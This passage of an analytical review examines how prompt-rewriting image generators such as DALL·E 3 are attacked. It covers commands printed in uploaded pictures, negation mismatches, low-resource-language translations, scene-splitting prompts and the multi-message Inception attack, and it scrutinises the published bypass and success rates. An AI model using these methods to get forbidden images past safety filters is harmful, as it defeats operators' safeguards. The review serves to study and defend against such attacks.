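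Villa and colleagues expect the technique to work on later systems with the same design. They may be right, since OpenAI's chat models still work in much the same way, but newer models may be less likely than the DALL·E 3 rewriter to reveal their instructions.

### Commands inside uploaded pictures

Many image services now accept pictures along with text, and a picture can contain writing. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues constructed an example of a command hidden in an image. An input filter that reads only the typed message will miss such a command, because it measures the harmfulness of only one part of the request x.

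Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, tested this on models that turn one picture into another. They printed short commands on portraits, then typed an unrelated request, such as making the picture look like old film. Some of the printed commands were for harmless changes to the person, such as adding glasses or a hat, and others were for nudity or blood. The printed commands shifted the new pictures towards what they described, in both open models and commercial ones from OpenAI and ByteDance.

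The researchers measured this effect with CLIPScore, which rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. A higher score means that the picture matches the command more closely, but it isn't an attack success rate and doesn't measure how many pictures would have broken a service's rules. The effect also doesn't require a language model that obeys the command. The open models in the test had no rewriter and used CLIP to turn the portrait, including its printed words, into numbers that guided the image generation. Earlier studies had found that a single printed word, without a command, could also change the output. In the commercial systems, a language model may have read the command and acted on it, but the experiment can't separate that from printed words changing the picture without being treated as a command.

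*When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) describes an attack that puts the whole harmful instruction into the uploaded picture, using marks, arrows and written text, for example. Its highest success rates were 80.9% on Google's Nano Banana Pro and 70.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, so these figures don't describe a typical attempt. Editing models are also meant to act on arrows and handwritten notes, so the models were partly working as intended. The figures are good evidence that safety checks handled visual instructions badly. They are weaker evidence about rewriters, because they measure the whole system and don't show which component read the instruction.

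In both studies the attacker sends the command directly to the image service. Neither tests the indirect case, in which an unsuspecting user gives a chat assistant a document or web page and asks for an illustration, and a command planted in that source changes what the assistant tells the image model to draw. The nearest evidence comes from models that answer in text. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) compared commands planted in documents as ordinary text with the same commands in pictures of the pages. The attacks succeeded less often on average with pictures, but one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, still carried out commands to replace content 77.96% of the time.

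When attacks in that study failed, the models could often still transcribe the planted command and identify it as a command. They were more likely to obey it when a trusted user had authorised it, even though the page was the same. These results are encouraging for anyone designing a rewriter, although the models were writing answers, not prompts for an image generator.

One feature of OpenAI's newer image models separates instructions from content, at least in form. OpenAI asks developers in its guide to send circles and sketches that show where to edit on a separate transparent layer, not merged into the photograph. A service could in principle treat marks in that layer as instructions and any writing in the photograph as part of the scene. However, OpenAI presents the layer as an editing aid and does not promise that the model will ignore a command written in the photograph.

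## When the rewriter and the image model read words differently

Even a rewriter that follows its operator's instructions can cause trouble if it and the image model interpret text differently. Villa and colleagues found two such mismatches in DALL·E 3, one involving negation and the other involving languages that are rare on the web.

### A party that is not a birthday party

Suppose someone asks the birthday-party service for a children's party that is not a birthday party. The rewriter interprets "not" correctly and accepts the request because it breaks no rule. It describes a garden full of children and, to match the request, adds that this is not a birthday party. The text encoder then converts the description into numbers that strongly represent "birthday party" but barely represent "not", so the image model draws a cake with candles.

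Neither component would have caused this failure alone. The rewriter's text is harmless when read correctly. The image model would misread "not" even without a rewriter, but a crude word list in front of it would have blocked "birthday" regardless of the preceding word. The failure occurs because one component checks whether the request is acceptable and another, which handles grammar less well, draws the picture.

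The first section's formula can show this if we add the text encoder, E. The image model works from E(R(x)), the encoded version of the revised prompt. A check can correctly find that h(R(x)) is low even when E(R(x)) is close to the encoding of a forbidden scene. Villa and colleagues suspected that DALL·E 3 checks the encoder's output. Such a check might do better here, because it would use the same mistaken encoding as the image model.

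The relevant rules in DALL·E 3 covered public figures and copyrighted characters. A request that named a politician only to exclude that person didn't appear to break these rules, so the name could stay in the revised prompt.

### What a similarity of 95.64% means

To support this explanation, Villa and colleagues used a public version of CLIP to compare a phrase naming a politician with the phrase's negation. The embeddings of the two phrases had a cosine similarity of 95.64%.

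*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives some idea of what counts as high similarity. It used a language model to rewrite 2,216 harmful prompts in five English dialects. The average CLIP similarity between a prompt and its dialect version ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, depending on the dialect, while two different prompts about the same type of harm averaged only 0.41. The comparison is rough because the prompts were different, but adding "not" to the politician phrase seems to have changed its CLIP representation about as little as a change of dialect that keeps the meaning.

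The figure is still weaker evidence about DALL·E 3 than it looks. Betker and colleagues name T5 as that system's encoder, so the test probably used the wrong model. Two phrases that share nearly all their words would also score as similar with many encoders. As *SpaceVLM* (2025) points out, image models such as Stable Diffusion receive separate numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), so a single score for the whole phrase leaves out information the image model could use.

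Villa and colleagues illustrate the attack with two pictures that contradicted their prompts. One prompt asked for a politician without a face mask, and the other for a magazine cover that differed from a well-known one. The first picture breaks no obvious rule, and the second at most raises a copyright question. Villa and colleagues report neither a bypass rate nor an attack success rate, so the examples show that the mismatch occurred but not how often an attacker could exploit it.

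They suspect that CLIP's training is the cause. Captions describe what a picture shows and almost never mention what is missing from it. If that is right, the problem could extend beyond CLIP, because the image model also learns from captions.

### Negation in newer image models

Several newer image models, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, have replaced CLIP with a language model that handles negation much better. Stable Diffusion 3.5 combines CLIP with T5. If the encoder were the only cause of errors with negation, the newer models should have largely solved them.

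They haven't. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, tested eleven configurations of open image models on harmless prompts, such as one for a cup that isn't red. A picture counted as correct only if it contained every object named, so a model couldn't pass by leaving out the cup. Nine of the eleven did worse when a prompt contained one negated statement than when it contained one positive statement. These are some of the results:

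| Image model | Correct with one positive statement | Correct with one negated statement |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 76.3% | 42.6% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 57.9% | 47.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |

A model that often fails to draw what a prompt mentions will also often leave out what the prompt excludes, and a cup can be a color other than red by chance. The last row therefore doesn't show that the oldest model handles "not" best. The FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image results are more worrying, because those models are good at drawing what a prompt mentions. Across all eleven configurations, the picture showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out in 41.5% of the failed statements.

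A second study, which used human raters, found an even higher rate. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave raters pictures from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image without showing them the prompts, and asked whether particular things were present. Raters saw the thing the prompt had excluded in 87.3% of the pictures. They often disagreed with one another, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but only a very large error would change the conclusion.

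The same study uses an automated score to compare how strongly a thing appears when users request it and when they exclude it. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that ignored negation would score 0. For prompts with a plain "no" or "not", Qwen-Image scored 0.011 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.012, so a language-model encoder showed no advantage in that comparison. FLUX.2 scored somewhat higher, at 0.027. All three scored higher when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean".

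Two commercial models did better than the open models, though still poorly. On identical prompts, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 scored 0.093, compared with an average of 0.027 for the three open models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image had a similar lead, but Midjourney v7 had none. The automated score is probably too harsh, since the raters found complete successes in 6.2% of cases and the software in only 0.5%. Gautam and colleagues didn't test whether a rewriter contributed to the two models' lead.

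Attempts to repair the encoder have had mixed results. *SpaceVLM* changed how CLIP represents excluded things and improved an older image model's accuracy on 107 negated prompts by up to 37%. But when Elfatairy and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 a version of CLIP trained to recognise negation, its overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also differed in another setting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the encoder's effect. Elfatairy's team argues that a better encoding of "not red" helps only if the image model has learned to act on it, which seems right given how little the language-model encoders have helped.

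The rewriter may be the easier place to fix this. If it didn't mention the excluded thing in the revised prompt, the image model would have no misleading word to act on, and honest users would get better pictures too. At the birthday service, for example, the rewriter could describe only the garden, the children and the sandwiches.

These studies used harmless prompts and didn't try to get past any safety rules. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the negation attack on a current commercial generator. *Question, Then Affirm* (Xu, Wang and Zhu, 2026) found a related weakness in a recent one, OpenAI's gpt-image-2, whose refusals depended more on a statement's grammatical form than on what the finished picture conveyed.

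### Why English safety training transfers poorly

A language model learns many languages from web text during its first stage of training. Developers then teach it to refuse harmful requests, using mostly English examples. The model may therefore understand a harmful request in another language without recognizing that it should refuse. Earlier researchers jailbroke chatbots this way by translating harmful questions into low-resource languages, which have little training data.

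*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) looked for the cause inside the models by measuring the internal signal that accompanies refusals in English. In most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts in four African languages produced less than 10% of the English signal. The paper argues that the models encode the prompts' meaning but don't connect it to refusal. Its evidence that they encode the meaning is less direct, because it comes from comparing literal translations with locally adapted versions of the same prompts. A model could represent the two versions similarly even if it captured the meaning of neither very well.

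In an image generator, the rewriter also translates. Suppose a user writes a harmful request in a low-resource language. The rewriter can turn it into a detailed English description, but its training to refuse or soften such requests has little effect. The image model then receives a fluent English version of a request it might not have been able to process in the original language.

That inability can be an accidental protection. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) switched off the external safeguards on seven image generators and gave them harmful prompts in English and Chinese. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced unsafe pictures 28% and 20% of the time in English, but never in Chinese, because they couldn't interpret the prompts. Janus Pro, a multimodal language model that draws pictures itself, produced them 61% of the time in English and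 20% in Chinese. Chinese is not a low-resource language, so the experiment provides little evidence about gaps in safety training, but it does suggest that a service loses this accidental protection when it adds a capable translator.

### Results in 27 languages

DALL·E 3 tended to accept more of Villa and colleagues' translated prompts in languages with a smaller share of web pages. It apparently accepted 33 of the 126 English requests (26%). Subtracting these from the totals leaves 1,717 of 3,276 requests accepted (52%) in the other 26 languages. Rates varied widely, especially among the rarest languages, some of which did not have high rates.

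One reason for the variation may be that a model is less likely to produce harmful content when it understands the request poorly. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) calls this "safety-by-failure". In its tests of models that answer in text, one model gave unsafe answers to 4% to 6% of harmful questions in two lower-resource languages, compared with mostly 24% to 33% in widely used languages. Similarly, a rewriter that barely understands a request may accept it but describe something else. At the birthday service, a garbled translation might produce a picture of a picnic, which would raise the bypass rate but not the attack success rate.

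One of the two prefixes in the DALL·E 3 study adds to this problem because it included an instruction not to translate. If the rewriter followed it, the image model may not have been able to read the resulting text, so some of the accepted prompts in rare languages may have been useless to an attacker.

They also ran an image classifier on the pictures, which gives a better idea of success. The worst language produced more than 2.3 times as many harmful pictures as English, but both counts were small. The chart's scale ends at 20 harmful pictures per language, so if no bar runs off it, the worst language produced at most 20 from 126 requests (16%), and English at most 8.

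Counts that low can differ substantially by chance. If every language really produced about 8 harmful pictures on average, the highest of the 26 others would typically reach about 14, or 1.75 times the English figure. Chance could therefore explain a good part of the worst result, though probably not all of it. It could easily explain the result for the second language that Villa and colleagues single out, which produced 1.4 times as many harmful pictures as English. The acceptance rate is only a bypass rate, but its doubling rests on far more data and is the more reliable finding.

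### Other languages in current generators

No published study appears to have repeated this attack on a current commercial generator either. Newer research shows that some of the conditions it relied on have changed.

The rewriter no longer always translates. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, sent 8,960 everyday prompts in 15 languages to three commercial systems. DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, but GPT-Image-1.5 returned 52.6% of them in other languages. A post-rewrite check that works well only in English would have suited the first two systems better than the third. (Villa and colleagues recommend translating requests before checking them, which a later section discusses.)

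In that study, Imagen 4 refused no prompts. After up to five retries, DALL·E 3 still blocked 152 prompts and GPT-Image-1.5 blocked 105, and these were disproportionately political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries. These refusals also don't fit the simple idea that safeguards are weaker outside English. But each prompt about a country was in a language spoken there, so it is hard to tell whether the language or the place caused the refusal. None of the prompts were designed to be harmful, so the results don't show how either system would treat an attack.

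Image models are also becoming less dependent on a translator. *Lens* (2026), an image model trained mainly on English captions, can follow prompts in other languages to some extent because its encoder is a language model. But in preliminary tests for *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), open image models still followed prompts in two other languages less reliably than in English and Chinese. As image models get better at following prompts in more languages, the accidental protection that Leng and colleagues observed will probably weaken, even in services with no rewriter.

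Text-checking tools have improved in widely used languages, but their results still depend on wording that makes little difference to the image model. In tests by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English and between 27.7% and 31.9% in the standard forms of two other major languages. Dialects lowered the rate, to 25.4% in the worst English case and from 31.9% to 24.1% in a regional variety of one of the other languages. The English dialects hardly changed how harmful Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures were. Kim and colleagues couldn't test the filters inside commercial generators, but a service that relied on this API would miss more harmful requests written in dialect and produce much the same pictures.

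## A forbidden scene described as harmless parts in one prompt

A safety check can also fail on a text that every component processes correctly. Many forbidden pictures consist of things that would each be acceptable alone. A scene-splitting attack describes these things one after another in a single prompt, with no sentence that a filter would flag.

In *Divide-and-Conquer Attack*, Deng and Chen (2023) used language models to write such prompts automatically, then sent them to DALL·E 3 and Midjourney V6, another commercial generator. The paper first appeared in December 2023 and was last revised in November 2024. In earlier versions, Deng and Chen wrote that DALL·E 3's rewriter gave them the idea that an attacker could also use a language model to rework prompts.

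### Harm that lies in a combination

Suppose a user asks the birthday service for six children at a garden table, all wearing pointed paper hats and looking at a girl who has a cake with six lit candles in front of her. Each of these details can appear without a birthday. Children often sit at tables, people wear paper hats at New Year, and a cake with candles could stand in a bakery window. The rule forbids only the birthday party that the details form together, and the prompt never mentions a birthday or a party. An image model that follows the prompt still draws one.

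Deng and Chen distinguish content forbidden because of one thing in the picture from content forbidden because of how several things interact. A copyrighted cartoon character breaks the rules just by appearing. In a picture of a robbery, each person would be acceptable alone, but what one does to the other breaks the rules. Deng and Chen put most pictures that are violent, racist or sexual in the second group. An attacker can also split a single forbidden thing by describing its features separately.

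Text filters were known to be weak against such prompts. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) concluded that existing defences did somewhat better against prompts with explicit harmful words than against prompts that leave those words out.

A later study, by Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, gives the idea a formal definition. Let F be an ideal judge that gives 1 to anything safe and 0 to anything unsafe. Let G be the generator, and let v₁ ⊕ v₂ be two things combined in one scene. The harm lies in the combination when

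F(v₁) = 1 and F(v₂) = 1, but F(G(v₁ ⊕ v₂)) = 0.

A filter that reacts to words and phrases in effect estimates the first two values, while the service's rule concerns the third. A language model that reads the whole description could estimate the third value, but only by inferring what the scene would look like.

Showing a judge the parts separately can test whether the harm lies in their combination. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) does this with pictures and questions about them. A pair qualifies only if the question looks innocent to a reader who hasn't seen the picture but becomes harmful together with it. The training data also pairs each picture with a harmless question and a helpful answer, so that a model learns to refuse the combination rather than the picture.

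Deng and Chen's attack would not always pass such a test, because it doesn't rely on splitting alone. The attacker's language model also rewords any part that would look suspicious by itself. Some of the successes may therefore be due more to euphemism than to splitting, and the published success rates combine the two.

### The attacker's model and the service's model

The attack on DALL·E 3 involves two language models. The attacker's model splits the forbidden scene into parts, rewords the suspicious ones and joins all the parts into one long description, without contacting the image service. The service's model, the prompt rewriter, then either refuses the description or restates it.

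Deng and Chen tested six models for writing attack prompts, from GPT-4 down to Qwen-14B, a much smaller model that an attacker could run on a private server. In some runs, GPT-4 both wrote the disguised description and then accepted or refused it. An attack prompt from GPT-4 cost about 3.5 cents. Earlier versions of the paper claimed 1,000 attacks per dollar with Qwen-14B, but the latest version gives 83.

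### Bypass rates on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney

For the main test, Deng and Chen wrote 100 forbidden prompts, called VBCDE, with about 20 each on violence, gore, illegal activities, discrimination and pornography. They first confirmed that the services refused all 100 as originally worded. The attacker's six models then turned them into 3,600 attack prompts, an average of 36 versions of each scene. The large number of attempts makes the results look more general than they are, because a scene that is easy to disguise counts about 36 times.

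The latest version of the paper reports a bypass rate of 74.8% on DALL·E 3 and 64% on Midjourney V6 with GPT-4 as the attacker's model. The Midjourney test produced only 100 images from 25 prompts, because Midjourney draws four per prompt. If its filter passed or blocked each prompt as a whole, 64% means that 16 of the 25 passed, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. That range is too wide to show that Midjourney resisted the attack better than DALL·E 3.

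Erotic prompts had the lowest bypass rate. Deng and Chen had expected this, because OpenAI's system card describes extra work on sexual content.

The paper's headline figures differ between versions. In the first version, the average bypass rate on DALL·E 3 was 82.1%, but half of the topics in that average were copyrighted characters and artists' styles, which usually passed more easily. With Qwen-14B, for example, the average over all four topics was 75.5%, while discriminatory scenes passed 67% of the time and violent or illegal ones 65%.

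In a middle version, Deng and Chen moved copyright into a separate test. They reported an average of 80.4% for VBCDE in the body, but more than 85% for DALL·E 3 and more than 75% for Midjourney in the abstract. The higher figures may include repeat tests of prompts that had already worked. The change of topics can't explain the later drop to 74.8%. OpenAI may have tightened its filters between tests, or Deng and Chen may have calculated the average differently.

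The repeat tests have higher rates because Deng and Chen chose 180 attack prompts that had already produced pictures close to the forbidden scene. They sent each prompt to DALL·E 3 ten more times. Half the prompts passed every time, and the rest passed at least six times. These rates show how stable a successful prompt is, so they can't be used to estimate how often a new one would work. The stability is still notable, given the rewriter's randomness.

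### How many of the pictures were forbidden

All these figures are bypass rates. The first version of the paper also reports something close to an attack success rate. People who checked the pictures from the initial attempts found the intended forbidden content in 18.9% of cases, on average across three topics. The percentage for every topic and attacker's model is a whole number, as are the bypass rates, which suggests that Deng and Chen counted successes out of 100 attempts rather than only the prompts that passed. If so, the service accepted roughly four-fifths of all attack prompts but drew the forbidden scene for only about one-fifth of all attack prompts.

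The reviewers were strict, rejecting a picture of a famous cartoon character, for instance, if the feet were the wrong colour. The success rate also varied widely with the attacker's model, from 10.0% for Qwen-14B to 30.0% for GPT-4.

Success was higher in the repeat tests, at 34.7% under the same strict standard. In the middle version, volunteers of different ages and backgrounds judged about half of the repeat pictures harmful. Deng and Chen chose the prompts for these tests because their first pictures matched the forbidden scene well, so neither figure represents a typical attempt.

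GPT-4 also reviewed the repeat pictures and flagged 47.4% of them in the first version. It wasn't a reliable judge of copyright. Of 600 pictures meant to copy an artist's style, it flagged 72 as possible copyright violations but correctly identified what they infringed in only 2.

The paper's other measure, CLIP similarity, is less useful for this attack. The researchers compared the pictures with the original forbidden prompts and got scores close to 0.274, the average for 100 harmless prompts and their pictures. But CLIP could give a high score to a picture that contains all the right things in the wrong relation to each other. A picture of children, a cake and some candles spread around a garden might match "birthday party" quite well even if it doesn't show a party.

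The gore results fit the argument about relations better than the erotic results do. Volunteers found far fewer harmful pictures among the bloody scenes. Deng and Chen explain that the harm in such a scene comes mostly from the blood itself, which leaves little to split into harmless parts, so the attack prompts lost much of what made the original harmful. The low bypass rate for erotic prompts may instead be due to OpenAI's stricter rules.

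### How much the service's rewriter contributed

The study doesn't compare DALL·E 3's rewriter with one that copies its input, so its results don't show how much the rewriter helped. The attack's mechanism suggests that rewriting contributes little to the bypass rate. In the first section's example of "a girl turning six", the rewriter added the cake and candles, but here the request x already contains the whole scene, and a perfect input filter would reject it. The attack needs only an input filter that wrongly accepts x and an image model that follows a long description, so it could work even if R(x) = x.

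Zhang and colleagues provide good evidence that image models can assemble harmful scenes unaided. They sent prompts that combine two harmless things directly to ten open image models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both things in 49% of its pictures, and 41% of all its pictures were harmful because of the combination. For the much newer Stable Diffusion 3.5, the figures were 93% and 91%. The older model produced fewer harmful pictures mainly because it often left something out.

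OpenAI's GPT-image-2, accessed through its API, drew a harmful combination for 84% of a smaller set of prompts. An automated classifier judged the pictures, and some combinations break a rule only by insinuation, so people could reasonably disagree about them. The paper's most striking result, a 98% harmful rate for the open model FLUX.1, deserves less weight than the others because the researchers had used FLUX.1's pictures to decide which prompts to keep, so its harmful rate on those prompts was bound to be high.

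These results also suggest that a rewriter could contribute to the attack by helping the image model follow the prompt, if models that follow prompts more faithfully draw more of the harmful combinations. But DALL·E 3's rewriter helped mostly with short prompts, and Deng and Chen's attack prompts typically ran to several hundred tokens. The rewriter probably had to condense them, which might have tied the scattered parts into a clearer scene but might also have dropped or softened some of them.

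A rewriter that understood the scene could also have refused it, or named it in the revised prompt, making it easier for a post-rewrite check to catch. At the birthday service, it could have replaced the whole paragraph with "a girl's birthday party", which a simple word list after the rewriter would have blocked. While testing DALL·E 3, Deng and Chen noticed that GPT-4 could make sense of fragmented prompts but also helped to recognise unethical ones.

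In the latest version of their paper, Deng and Chen report that over 95% of attack prompts still got past the filters when they were summarised first. Since only about three-quarters of the original attack prompts passed, the test probably used prompts that had already succeeded. They describe the test in a sentence or two and plan a proper study. Still, the result counts against the idea that a language model will name a forbidden scene when it has to summarise the prompt.

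The Midjourney results can't replace the missing comparison, even though Deng and Chen describe a language model rewriting prompts only in DALL·E 3. GPT-4 judged fewer of Midjourney's pictures harmful, which Deng and Chen attribute to Midjourney's weaker understanding of prompts. DALL·E 3's rewriter could have contributed to that difference, but the two services also had different image models and filters, and Midjourney blocked some requests with a word list at the start.

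At the time, researchers could have checked whether DALL·E 3's revised prompts named the forbidden scene, described it only in parts or left it out. They could now send the same attack prompts through the OpenAI API that revises them and the one that apparently doesn't. That would come close to the missing comparison if both used the same image model and filters.

On present evidence, the rewriter's clearest contribution to the attack was that it accepted most of the descriptions, even though it was the component best able to detect the forbidden scene that the harmless parts formed together. It is unknown whether its rewriting then made the forbidden picture more or less likely.

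### A retest with much lower rates

Zhao and colleagues later tested the divide-and-conquer attack as a baseline for their own method, on a system they had built. The attack succeeded on 9.7% of the VBCDE prompts, 16.7% of the 30 harmful prompts in UnsafeDiff, and 9.2% of 1,000 prompts from a larger collection called I2P. The higher rate on UnsafeDiff represents only five prompts, so it may not reflect a real difference.

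It would be easy to conclude that the attack had stopped working, but almost everything about the two tests is different.

| | Deng and Chen, latest version | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the rate counts | Accepted prompts | Pictures judged unsafe |
| Rate on VBCDE | 74.8% | 9.7% |
| Image model | DALL·E 3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
| Prompt rewriter | GPT-4 | None for single prompts |
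| Filters | OpenAI's own, details unpublished | OpenAI's public moderation tools for text and pictures |

The difference in metrics probably explains most of the gap. The retest counted an attack as successful only if the prompt passed the text filter, the picture passed the picture filter, and GPT-4o then judged the picture unsafe. The fairer comparison is with the human review in Deng and Chen's first version, which found a success rate of about 20% without the copyrighted characters. By that comparison, the retest found roughly half the earlier rate rather than an eighth.

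GPT-4o, which judged the pictures, may have undercounted successes slightly. In a check against human reviewers, it missed 6.3% of the unsafe pictures and never labeled a safe one unsafe. This error is far too small to explain the remaining difference.

The picture filter is a more likely cause. The text of a scene-splitting attack hides how the parts of the scene relate, but the picture has to show it. DALL·E 3 also had an output filter, but that filter let through many pictures that GPT-4 flagged as inappropriate. Deng and Chen suspected that the cost kept OpenAI from checking every picture thoroughly. The moderation tool in the retest covers violence and self-harm as well as sexual content, so it may have caught pictures that DALL·E 3's filter let through. However, Zhao and colleagues report this attack's results only with both filters on, so their results don't show how many successes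 the picture filter prevented.

The rate could also have been lower because Stable Diffusion 3.5 was worse than DALL·E 3 at turning a long, indirect description into the intended scene, or because the test lacked the rewriter, which may have helped join the parts together.

Zhao and colleagues also attacked three commercial chat services, including ChatGPT, but didn't try the divide-and-conquer attack on them. Their result on the simulated system is therefore the closest thing to a test of the attack without a rewriter. The attack still succeeded there about one time in ten, against filters on both the text and the picture, so it can't need a rewriter to work.

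## A forbidden scene spread over a conversation

When a single prompt describes a forbidden scene in harmless parts, the input filter can still check all the parts together. If the filter checks only the newest message, an attacker can avoid this by sending the parts in separate messages. The service then combines them itself, because it uses the earlier messages to draw the next picture. Inception, an attack built by Zhao and colleagues, is the clearest published case of a service reassembling a forbidden scene this way.

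Similar attacks on chatbots came first. In one, Crescendo, the requests start out innocuous and escalate until the conversation contains enough context for the chatbot to give a harmful answer. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes from such attacks that a detector has to consider the whole dialogue, because a score for one message can't capture an intention spread over several.

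### Three kinds of conversation memory

Zhao and colleagues sort conversation memory into three kinds. All three come with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications on language models.

The simplest kind keeps the full history by joining all the messages into one prompt, which the service sends to the image model. This loses nothing, but in a long chat the prompt fills up with repeated and outdated details.

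The second kind is a summary. After each message, a language model merges the new request xₙ with the previous summary sₙ₋₁:

sₙ = S(sₙ₋₁, xₙ).

The newest summary goes to the image model, so it serves as the revised prompt, and the language model that writes it serves as the prompt rewriter.

The third kind is retrieval, in which the service stores each message as a list of numbers and fetches the few whose numbers best match the current request. In Zhao's tests, it considered only five messages.

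Suppose a user of the birthday service asks for a garden table with a cake, then children, then candles, and finally paper hats. With full history, the image model receives all four requests in order. A summariser might write one sentence about children in paper hats around a candlelit cake, while retrieval might fetch the cake and the candles but miss the children. In all three cases, a filter that checks only the newest message gets only the request for paper hats.

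Zhao and colleagues suggest that filters check only the newest message largely because a memory may combine messages as numbers, which leaves no text to check. That can't be the whole explanation, because full histories and summaries are text, and a retrieval system can look up the messages behind its numbers, as one of the paper's experimental defences does. Outsiders also can't easily tell which services check only the newest message. In the DALL·E 3 system card, OpenAI mentions classifiers for messages between ChatGPT and its users but doesn't specify whether they check the messages one at a time.

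The paper cites the same card as evidence that DALL·E 3 used summary memory. OpenAI describes ChatGPT rewriting the text it submits to the image model. A chat model that reads the conversation and then writes one prompt does much the same job as a summariser, so the claim is a fair description of the effect. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT replaced the original messages with a running summary, which matters because repeated summarising affects the attack in its own way.

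### Why enough messages should get past any filter

Zhao and colleagues give a short argument for why splitting works. Let H be the harmfulness of the whole scene, and let the filter approve a message only if its harmfulness is below ε. If the attacker spreads H evenly over N messages, each one carries H/N, and

H/N < ε whenever N > H/ε.

However strict the filter is, then, some number of messages will get past it.

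Suppose the birthday service scores each text for how strongly it suggests a birthday party, and its filter blocks any message that scores 2 or more. The whole scene scores 9. If the score were split evenly over four messages, each would score 2.25 and the filter would block them. With five messages, each would score 1.8 and pass.

This argument assumes that the total harm in a scene, like weight, stays the same however it is divided. That is false for the scenes described in the last section. A table, some children and a few paper hats might each score 0, with the whole 9 coming from their combination. The argument understates the problem for these scenes, because the attacker would need fewer messages than the formula gives. Two could be enough if each left out something essential.

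The assumption of even division errs in the other direction. The attacker needs every message to score below ε, not just the average. If the cake has "Happy 6th birthday" written on it, the request for the cake might score 6 by itself. Spreading the other 3 points over a hundred messages would lower the average to 0.09, but the filter would still block that request.

Zhao and colleagues accept that the division won't be perfectly even, especially with few messages, but argue that it can in principle continue indefinitely. That is true only if every part of the scene can be divided further and still be recognisable. Deng and Chen's results for gore suggest that some parts can't, because the harm in those pictures came mostly from the blood itself. Inception also had a practical limit, since in some failed attempts the attacker reached the maximum number of requests while at least one message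 still had plainly violent wording.

### When summarising washes out the scene

The argument also depends on the memory ending up with the original scene. To test this, Zhao and colleagues switched the filters off, fed in forbidden prompts piece by piece and compared the memory's contents with the original prompts. They used SBERT, a model that rates how close two texts are in meaning, and took 0.8 as the threshold for having the same meaning. On the 30 prompts in UnsafeDiff, full history scored 0.880, retrieval 0.801 and summaries 0.755. On VBCDE, the 100 prompts that Deng and Chen wrote, summaries scored 0.817 and retrieval 0.650. By that threshold, summaries kept the meaning of the VBCDE prompts but fell slightly short on UnsafeDiff.

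Some attacks failed for this reason. When the attacker divided a scene into many mild pieces, every piece passed the filter, but repeated summarising weakened or changed the request. In the paper's example, a scene of physical violence came out with no violence in it. At the birthday service, the final summary might describe children spending an afternoon in the garden, and the image model would draw a picnic.

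This is a kind of softening, although nobody designed it as a protection. It also sets a maximum number of messages for the attack, while the filter sets a minimum. Suppose each round of summarising keeps 95% of what makes the scene recognisable as a birthday party, and the image model needs at least 60% to draw one. After nine rounds 63% is left, and after ten just under 60%, so the attack can use at most nine messages. It needs at least five to pass the filter. If the service halved the filter's limit from 2 to 1, the attack would need at least ten messages and would fail, because the image model could no longer draw the party after ten rounds.

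In practice the loss would be less regular, and a stricter filter would also block more legitimate requests. The paper describes such failures but doesn't report how common they were. Still, if each extra message loses part of the scene, an attacker can't divide it endlessly as in the threshold argument. A service that keeps the full history doesn't have this accidental protection.

### Results on a simulated service

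Outsiders can't inspect or change the memory of a commercial service, so Zhao and colleagues built their own service, VisionFlow, and released it as open source. OpenAI's public moderation tool checks each message. VisionFlow then combines the message with the memory, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws a picture, which a second OpenAI tool checks. If the picture passes, VisionFlow shows it to the user and adds the message to memory. If the message or picture fails its check, VisionFlow discards the message.

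Discarding blocked messages helps a persistent attacker. The earlier parts of the scene stay in memory but the blocked request does not, so the attacker can replace it with something milder and continue.

Inception succeeded on 32.3% of the VBCDE prompts. The best earlier method, SneakyPrompt, which searches automatically for replacement words, succeeded on 12.3%. Inception also needed fewer requests, about 12 per prompt compared with 34. It succeeded on 28.7% of UnsafeDiff and 26.8% of the I2P prompts, well above the divide-and-conquer attack's rates in the same tests. These are attack success rates, with both filters switched on. (The picture filter was harder to beat than the text filter, as a later section explains.)

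Using several messages wasn't enough by itself. The researchers also adapted Chain-of-Attack, a multi-message attack on chatbots, and it succeeded on only 4.7% of VBCDE and 5.3% of UnsafeDiff. Chain-of-Attack hides a harmful request in innocent context. A chatbot can tell the context from the request, but an image model tends to draw both. For example, a request for a birthday party after a long discussion of garden furniture might produce a picture of garden furniture.

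A version of Inception that didn't split the request is a better test of what the conversation contributed. A language model reworded the whole prompt, and the attacker sent it in one message. This version succeeded on 16.7% of UnsafeDiff, compared with 28.7% for the full attack, so spreading the scene over several messages seems to have raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. With only 30 prompts, that is a difference of three or four scenes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

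The choice of image model mattered much less. With two other open models in place of Stable Diffusion 3.5, the attack succeeded on 34.3% and 31.7% of VBCDE. Translating the messages into French or German also made little difference.

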